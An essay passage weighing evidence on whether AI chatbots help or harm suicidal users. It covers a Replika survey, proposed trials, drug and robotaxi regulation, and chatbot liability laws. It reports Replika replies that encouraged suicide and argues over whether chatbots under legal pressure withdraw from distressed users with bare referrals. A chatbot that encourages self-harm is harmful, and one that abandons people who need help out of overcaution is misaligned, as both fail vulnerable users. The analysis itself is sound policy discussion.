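Claims that a chatbot saved lives need the same scrutiny as claims that one caused deaths. The best-known claim that one saved lives comes from Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*. They surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and 30 wrote, without being asked, that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. One student called Replika "solely responsible for me not taking my own life".

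The finding spread quickly. In Euronews, Carbonaro (2024) reported that chatbots "have been found to help struggling students avoid suicide". Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, cited the 30 students in arguing against holding AI companies liable. According to 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?*, Replika's founder talked about the result on podcasts to promote the app.

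The survey's recruitment method limits what it can show. The researchers emailed people from a list of Replika's users and accepted only those who had used the app for more than a month. This excluded anyone who felt worse and deleted it in the first week, as well as anyone who had died. Suppose an app stopped 100 students from attempting suicide and drove 100 others to attempt it. A survey like this would reach many of the first group, who are alive and probably still fond of the app, but few of the second. The app would therefore appear to reduce suicide attempts even though it had no net benefit.

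The survey also had no comparison group. Many suicidal crises pass, and someone who was talking to Replika when theirs passed may credit Replika. Other students might similarly credit a friend, a pet or a walk.

Even if all 30 accounts are accurate, they describe prevented suicide attempts. At WHO's rough ratio of attempts to deaths, that would correspond to one or two lives saved, which would still be well worth having. Nobody asked the students directly, so more than 30 of them may have believed that Replika had stopped them.

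The survey also covers an old version of Replika, because the researchers collected their data in late 2021, before several large changes to how it talked to users. 404 Media found screenshots on Reddit in which Replika encouraged suicide, and reported that many users blamed the changes for pushing them into crises. Like the 30 accounts of benefit, these posts lack a denominator and a comparison group, so they don't measure how much harm Replika did.

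Researchers could still learn more from the 30 students by reading, with their permission, the conversations from the nights in question, as lawyers read Adam Raine's. They could check what Replika wrote and what the student did next. If a student had described a plan and then dropped it during the conversation, that would be decent evidence of a rescue. Maples and colleagues warn of selection bias and want further study before anyone concludes whether such apps work.

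### Trials a company could run now

The easiest trial would show every flagged user a crisis message but randomly assign its wording. A company might ask some users what is stopping them from calling and offer others the simple choice between two buttons. To detect a rise in helpline clicks from 10% to 11%, it would need about 15,000 flagged users in each group, a small fraction of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning on ChatGPT each week. The same method could test how often a chatbot should repeat a referral after a refusal, which Nepal and colleagues say still needs experimental evidence.

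New features allow a second design, a staggered release. A company could offer a feature such as trusted contacts to another randomly chosen tenth of its accounts each week for ten weeks, using the accounts still waiting as the comparison group. It should count everyone who has been offered the feature, whether or not they switch it on, because people who name a trusted contact probably differ from people who don't. This design can reveal quick effects but would miss slow ones, such as users learning to hide their thoughts, because no comparison group remains after ten weeks.

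Both designs would still rely on surrogate outcomes unless the company could learn what happened to its users. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016), the published plan for the trial of the online course, shows how a health system does this. The researchers identified suicide attempts from medical records and insurance claims, and deaths from death certificates, without contacting the patients again.

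A chatbot company doesn't have its users' medical records, but an independent research body could link those records to safeguard versions for users who agree. Each volunteer would give the research body their name and date of birth, and the company would send it only a code for the version of the safeguard that volunteer had. The company would never see the medical records, and the researchers would never see the conversations. It would be best to ask for consent before any crisis, because a person in the middle of one can't easily weigh up whether to join a study.

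If a tenth of ChatGPT's users volunteered, they would include about 120,000 of the people who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. In the trial of the online course, roughly 3% of patients harmed themselves within 18 months. If the volunteers had a similar rate, about 50,000 in each group would be enough to detect a 10% fall in self-harm, while detecting the same fall in deaths would take around 600,000. The volunteers might not resemble other users, but the comparison between the two groups would still be fair.

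The most obvious ethical objection is that a trial withholds help from people who might die, but this applies least to the test of wording. For the other designs, the reply is that nobody yet knows whether the new feature helps. The health systems' ethics boards raised this objection too, and Simon and colleagues answered that patients in the usual-care group would get the same treatment as they would without the trial. Those patients ended up better off than the ones offered the course.

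Consent is a harder problem. Koko's users had accepted terms that allowed the company to share their posts for research, but few people read such terms. Jaroszewski and colleagues leave open how much users should know about experiments on them, and whether health apps should meet a higher standard than other apps. Simon and colleagues randomised patients without asking first, because a trial limited to people who had agreed to outreach could not measure its effect on everyone else. Patients who were offered outreach also received an explanation and could refuse. Ethics boards at the health systems approved this design, and a chatbot company should need similar outside approval.

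Companies already experiment on their users. Koko assigned people to two versions of its crisis prompt with the same tool it used to test features such as the app's colours. A company that rewrites its crisis message for everyone at once exposes more people to the same risk and learns less.

A trial can also have rules for stopping. Simon and colleagues planned to compare the groups three times a year for signs of increased harm, because reviewing suicide attempts one at a time could not show whether a programme had caused them. They did not plan to stop early for signs of benefit. A chatbot company could check its own data every week, but hospital records would still take months to arrive.

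These precautions don't remove the risk. The ethics boards had accepted that both programmes carried minimal risk, yet 44 more people harmed themselves in the group offered the online course than in the usual-care group. Opponents of such trials can fairly point to those patients. But if the health systems had offered the course to everyone, they would have had no comparison group, and the extra cases would have looked like the self-harm expected among people already at risk.

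## What followed when authorities acted on a few striking harms

Governments rarely have evidence from trials when a harm reaches the news, but they have often acted anyway. Researchers have since studied what followed some of the older decisions. An American drug warning from 2004 is the closest parallel to chatbot safeguards because it also concerned young people and suicide.

### The warning on antidepressants

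In October 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required all antidepressants to carry a boxed warning that they could increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) describes how the alarm began a year earlier with trials of one drug, paroxetine, many of them unpublished. Drug companies had recorded suicidal events inconsistently, so the FDA had outside experts reclassify the reports without knowing who had taken the drug. The original article on one paroxetine trial listed five suicidal events among patients on the drug, mostly under the label "emotional lability". The FDA's experts counted eight, and an independent team later counted ten.

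The FDA then pooled 24 short trials with more than 4,400 young patients. *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* (Dawson and Pies, 2026) reports that 4% of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, against 2% of those on a placebo. The FDA therefore had randomised evidence of harm as well as anecdotes, but only for a surrogate outcome, since nobody in the trials died by suicide. If half of the patients took a drug, their suicide rate could still have been as high as 140 per 100,000 over a few months, by the rule of three, so the trials could not show whether antidepressants caused or prevented suicides.

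The drugs also had benefits. In a 2007 analysis of 27 trials, summarised in NEJM Clinician's *Slightly increased risk for suicidal ideation with antidepressant use*, 61% of depressed young patients improved on a drug and 50% on a placebo. For every 100 patients treated, about 11 more would improve than on a placebo and, on the FDA's figures, two more would have suicidal thoughts or behaviour. A doctor could reasonably prescribe on those odds while monitoring the patient closely, and the FDA wanted closer monitoring.

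The FDA got a fall in prescribing instead. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*, studied the records of 11 American health plans from 2000 to 2010. They used an *interrupted time series*, which projects the trend from before an event and compares it with what happened afterwards. As few records identified suicide attempts reliably, they counted hospital and emergency treatment for poisoning by psychotropic drugs, such as tranquillisers. Their results for the second year after the warnings were:

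| Age | Antidepressant use | Poisonings (uncertainty range) | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | Down 31% | Up 22% (5% to 39%) | No change found |
| 18–29 | Down 24% | Up 34% (27% to 40%) | No change found |
| 30–64 | Down 15% | Up 5% (−7% to 17%) | No change found |

If the fall in prescribing caused all the extra poisonings, about one extra poisoning occurred for every 300 to 350 young people who went without an antidepressant. Lu and colleagues concluded that the warnings and the frightening news coverage had probably backfired.

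Many researchers disagreed. The BMJ's *Antidepressants, FDA warnings, and suicide under the microscope . . . again* (2014) reports that the journal published seven critical letters, several about using poisonings to measure suicide attempts. Lu and colleagues had cited a validation study in which about 80% of such poisonings were suicide attempts. Spielmans and colleagues point out that this figure came from Canada, and the American figure in the same study was 67%. The measure also caught only about 40% of attempts.

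The measure's low sensitivity matters less than its inclusion of poisonings that were not suicide attempts, because a measure that always catches 40% of attempts will still rise when attempts rise. Mark Olfson, a psychiatrist quoted by PsychiatryOnline (2014), noted that accidental poisonings from stimulants had been increasing. If a third of the poisonings were not suicide attempts, and those rose by two-thirds, the total for adolescents would rise by 22% even if attempts did not. They would have to double to explain the apparent increase among young adults, which was the largest of any group. But when Lu and colleagues counted poisonings by all drugs, they found no change among young adults, so I doubt that attempts in this group rose by anything like a third.

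Spielmans and colleagues also object that antidepressant use changed by less than one percentage point. This is true of adolescents, whose use fell to about 1.5% from an expected 2.2%. The 31% fall describes the same change in relative terms, so each side of the argument can cite an accurate figure that suits it.

The finding on deaths is weak evidence because, among the 1.1 million adolescents in the study, between three and nine died by suicide in a typical quarter, too few to detect a rise or fall of 20%.

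Ten years later, Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, found 34 studies of the warnings and judged 11 of them well designed. They concluded that mental health care declined and that poisonings and suicide deaths then increased. Soumerai and Lu worked on both this review and the disputed study, so the two are not independent. Critics have cited other data that show no increase. An earlier claim that the boxed warning caused a jump in suicides also had a timing problem. The jump was between 2003 and 2004, but the FDA added the box only in October 2004, although it issued its first advisories in 2003.

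There is strong evidence that the warnings reduced prescribing. It is uncertain whether more young people attempted suicide as a result, and even more uncertain whether more died. It is also doubtful that the FDA got the closer monitoring it wanted. The only study of monitoring in the review found no increase, though HMP Global Learning Network reports that the reviewers urged caution about relying on so little research. The FDA could have arranged in advance to measure monitoring, attempts and deaths, which would have made these questions easier to answer.

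Other countries' experience suggests that the drop in prescribing need not last. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* examined the Netherlands and Britain, where use of the most common type of antidepressant doubled between 2000 and 2010 despite temporary changes around the warnings.

Regulators are still divided over suicide warnings. In January 2026 the FDA asked for their removal from weight-loss drugs after finding no increased risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Wants Suicide Warning Removed From Weight-Loss Drugs* (2026). In October, Britain's medicines regulator announced a new boxed warning for the leaflets in antidepressant packets. MHRA's *Antidepressants* (2026) says the agency's review began with patients and families who thought the leaflets did not make the risks clear. Personal accounts are good evidence of whether people noticed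 and understood a warning, but they don't reliably show how often a drug causes suicidal thoughts.

### A dragged pedestrian and 271 million miles

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxis.

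The crash was some evidence that Cruise's cars were less safe than Waymo's are now, but hardly any evidence that they were less safe than human drivers. Cruise's cars had driven about five million miles without a human driver. Average human drivers have a crash with a serious injury about once every 4.7 million miles, according to figures that Cruise's rival Waymo uses for comparison, so we would expect roughly one such crash from them over that distance. If Cruise had been as safe as Waymo now reports being, the chance of even one would have been about 5%.

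The car's behaviour after the collision was more informative. Its software misread the collision and carried out a manoeuvre meant for minor accidents, and every other car in the fleet might have done the same in that situation. A pause until Cruise fixed the software was easy to justify without statistics.

The department also accused Cruise of withholding information, saying the company's staff had first shown officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise denied this. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging to the officials. A regulator depends on a company's own account of its failures, so doubts about that account are a good reason to stop the cars, whatever the crash rate.

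Waymo's driverless taxis kept running, and there is now far more evidence about them. Through June 2026, they had covered about 271 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 841 fewer crashes that injured someone than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with serious injuries, it reports a reduction of 95%, or 55 crashes, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Three crashes are too few to measure the reduction precisely. Accounting for chance alone, it could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

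The calculations are Waymo's own, but an independent study broadly supports them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The exception was Austin, where Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers. Waymo had only recently begun driverless trips there, so that result probably rests on few miles.

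The comparison has other limits. Waymo's cars drive only on roads that the company has already mapped, as Quartz (2026) notes. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so beating it is not the same as beating a careful driver. People also leave many minor crashes unreported, so analysts have to estimate a correction. Deaths are still too rare to compare, because at the American rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about three over the distance Waymo has covered.

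In November 2026, California called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. The regulators' decision is compatible with the cars' excellent average safety record. A car can be much safer than a person on mapped city streets and still handle freeway roadworks badly, and an average over hundreds of millions of miles, mostly driven in other conditions, would not reveal this. By restricting only freeway driving, California could respond to a cluster of failures while keeping the taxis on other roads, where they seem to prevent injuries.

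Regulators have no equivalent figures for chatbots, so they cannot tell whether good results on average outweigh a striking case.

### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

Thalidomide, a sedative, went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. It caused severe malformations, often of the arms and legs, in about 10,000 babies worldwide before companies withdrew it. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking for better safety data and never approved the drug.

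Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide is a rare example of a safeguard's success that everyone could see, because Europe, where the drug was sold, served as the comparison group. If every country had refused the drug, nobody would have known what she had prevented, and the manufacturer could have kept complaining that she was slow.

The cases were also much better evidence than most striking harms are. These malformations had been so rare that a doctor who saw several in a few months could be almost sure that something new was causing them. Suicide, by contrast, is common enough that a few deaths among a chatbot's users are not enough to show that the chatbot caused them.

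In October 1962, Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments, which required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a new drug works. This was an odd response to thalidomide, because the drug had failed on safety and the FDA had kept it off the market under the old law. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices, and his bill had been struggling. Thalidomide birth defects in Europe gave the reform the political support it needed, though they were not the main argument for it.

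The reform still had important benefits. The FDA had experts review the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962, and eventually judged about 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Placebo-controlled trials also became routine, and without them the FDA could not have discovered the risk of suicidal thoughts in 2004.

The law also had drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that it had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and that patients had lost more from the delay than they gained. Others replied that the decline had begun before the law. Patients who died waiting for a drug that did not exist yet would be as hard to identify as those a safeguard saves, so I don't think anyone can say precisely how the law's benefits compare with its harms. But the law at least required companies to produce evidence, which let regulators correct later mistakes, including their own.

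### Why governments act after the harm

One reason governments neglect prevention is that voters don't reward it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared disaster spending in American counties with votes in presidential elections. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster, but not for preparation beforehand. They estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage, so voters were rewarding the less useful spending.

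Chatbots are very different from floods, but the political incentive is probably similar. A governor gets some credit for signing a law beside a grieving parent, but will probably get none for paying clinicians to read random chatbot conversations for two years, even if their findings prevent more deaths.

A second mechanism, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein describe in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), makes a danger seem more serious the more people talk about it. A few cases make the news, and people with little information of their own take other people's worry as evidence. Those who doubt the danger keep quiet to avoid looking callous, so each new listener hears more worry and less doubt than people privately feel. Activists and companies who understand the process can start it deliberately, and politicians eventually act on what looks like a consensus.

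This could plausibly happen with suicide. If an official told a bereaved family that well over a thousand of ChatGPT's users would be expected to die by suicide each week even without ChatGPT, the official might be right but would probably have to resign.

Kuran and Sunstein support their theory mostly with case histories, such as the panic over buried chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State. Such cases can show that alarm sometimes exceeds what the evidence supports, but not how often. The theory is also easy to abuse, because anyone who dislikes a campaign can call it a cascade. Kuran and Sunstein accept that a cascade can draw attention to a real danger people had ignored, and thalidomide is a good example. Alarm can also lead to fewer safeguards, as when Meta loosened its moderation after years of complaints about wrongful removals. To judge whether a law is sensible, we have to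 look at what it requires.

### What the chatbot laws require

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Its supporters included Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI character. To offer a companion chatbot, a company must have a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the company knows a user is a child, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

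From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and stating how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. That number will be hard to interpret because it leaves out the cases a safeguard missed and isn't measured against any total, such as the number of users. If each of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning on ChatGPT in a week received one referral, OpenAI would report about 62 million a year. The figure would rise if ChatGPT also referred every novelist who wrote about death, if users became more distressed, or if ChatGPT gained more users.

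California could make the reports much more useful by asking for the number of users, the share who received a referral, and the results of an audit of randomly chosen conversations. Giving a referral is a minimal standard that every chatbot in Nepal and colleagues' audit met, and counting referrals won't show what a chatbot does after the user refuses one.

New York's law took effect slightly earlier, in November 2025. It requires operators of AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services, and regularly remind users that they are not talking to a person. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties. It does not require public counts of referrals, so New Yorkers will learn even less from it about how well the safeguards work.

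State attorneys general have sued OpenAI, mainly over its public statements about safety. Such suits could make companies more careful about unsupported claims, which would be welcome, but company lawyers might also advise publishing fewer figures. OpenAI volunteered its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, and critics have used it against the company ever since.

Federal inquiries could help with this problem because an agency that can demand internal records could obtain denominators that families' lawyers would not think to request. The public would benefit only if the agency published its findings. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children, and federal inquiries continued in 2026.

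### Would more liability make chatbots safer?

Miers and Yeh argue that the new laws and lawsuits will make chatbots worse for people in distress. If a company can be held liable for any conversation that somebody later links to a death, its safest course is to refer users to 988, the American crisis line, at the first sign of sadness, or to end the conversation. Some users would feel ashamed or dismissed and stop confiding in anyone. Nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek professional help, so some of them might have nowhere else to turn. Miers and Yeh would prefer legal protection for companies and public funding for better ways to detect suicide risk.

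An example with invented numbers shows how the incentive could work. Suppose a company can choose between two ways of treating the same group of suicidal users:

| The chatbot's policy | Deaths prevented | Deaths that bad replies contribute to | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps talking and encourages the user to get help | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Gives a helpline number and ends the conversation | 20 | 1 | 19 |

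The first policy saves twice as many lives as the second but leads to ten lawsuits instead of one. Nobody pays the company for the 50 people it saved, and the 30 whom only the first policy would have saved can't sue if the company chooses the second. A company that cared only about liability would therefore end the conversations.

A complete shield would remove that incentive, but it would also remove the financial reason to reduce the ten deaths to five. The table is the weak point of the argument, because nobody knows whether talking at length saves more people than a brief referral does. Miers and Yeh cite a survey of people aged 12 to 21 in which 13% had used chatbots for mental health advice and more than 92% of those users found it helpful. But people can find advice helpful without it preventing a suicide.

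They also overstate what California's law does. SB 243 lets people sue over violations of its requirements, such as failing to have a protocol, but a death alone does not establish a violation. Ordinary lawsuits like the Raines', which did not need a new law, are the broader threat.

Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* supports Miers and Yeh with an example from the 1990s. A New York court treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher of its users' posts partly because it moderated them, which gave other services a reason not to moderate. Congress responded with Section 230, which protects platforms from most liability for what their users post.

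The analogy works in one respect. The Raines' lawyers use the hundreds of flags from OpenAI's own classifier as evidence of what the company knew. A company that scanned nothing would have no such flags, so a lawyer might advise it not to scan. California's and New York's laws partly fix this by requiring some form of detection. The analogy fails in another respect, because Section 230 protects companies from liability for other people's words, but a chatbot's reply comes from the company's own product.

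Plaintiffs reply that companies improved only after families sued them. The timing partly supports this. OpenAI admitted that its safeguards were weak in long conversations on the day the Raines sued. It introduced parental controls a month later and announced better replies to suicidal users the month after that. Character.AI announced new safety measures when Garcia sued in October 2024. The Raines also say that OpenAI loosened its rules on self-harm twice before anyone sued it over a suicide, which would mean it was not steadily becoming more cautious on its own.

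But companies also faced news coverage, new laws and their own employees' concerns in those months, so we can't conclude from the timing that the lawsuits caused the changes. OpenAI may already have started some of the work. Companies that were sued earlier or more often also didn't consistently have safer models. In Liao and colleagues' tests in October 2026, Character.AI's characters did worst, two years after the first suit against the company. ChatGPT's model did far better, although OpenAI had been sued much more often. Claude did best, and its maker was not a defendant in the first ten suits.

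Character.AI decided in late 2025 to stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Plaintiffs can argue that this protected children from a dangerous product, while Miers and Yeh can argue that a company under legal pressure abandoned the young people who relied on it. The plaintiffs have the better argument, given how those characters performed a year later, but the same ban would be harder to defend for a chatbot that usually helped.

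The larger chatbots have not generally withdrawn from suicidal users, although Miers and Yeh feared they would. In an audit by Nepal and colleagues, most of them went on talking after the user refused a referral. Most of the cases have not reached trial, and the chatbots could still withdraw once juries begin awarding damages.

Narrower liability would meet much of the objection. If courts asked whether a careful developer would have allowed a chatbot's reply, a company could keep talking to suicidal users without being liable for every death. But jurors would know about the death and judge the reply with hindsight. Legislators could reduce this effect by protecting companies whose chatbots pass regular independent audits, while leaving them liable for replies that no reasonable standard would permit, such as advice to hide a suicide plan from one's family. This protection would have to end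 if a company concealed failures from its auditors, as California thought Cruise had from its regulators.

The dispute over whether liability makes chatbots avoid people is also easier to settle than most in this field. Companies could report, for each month since early 2025, how often their chatbots ended a conversation about suicide or gave only a helpline number. If those rates rose after each new lawsuit or law, both for users who were merely sad and for users in danger, Miers and Yeh would have strong evidence for their view.
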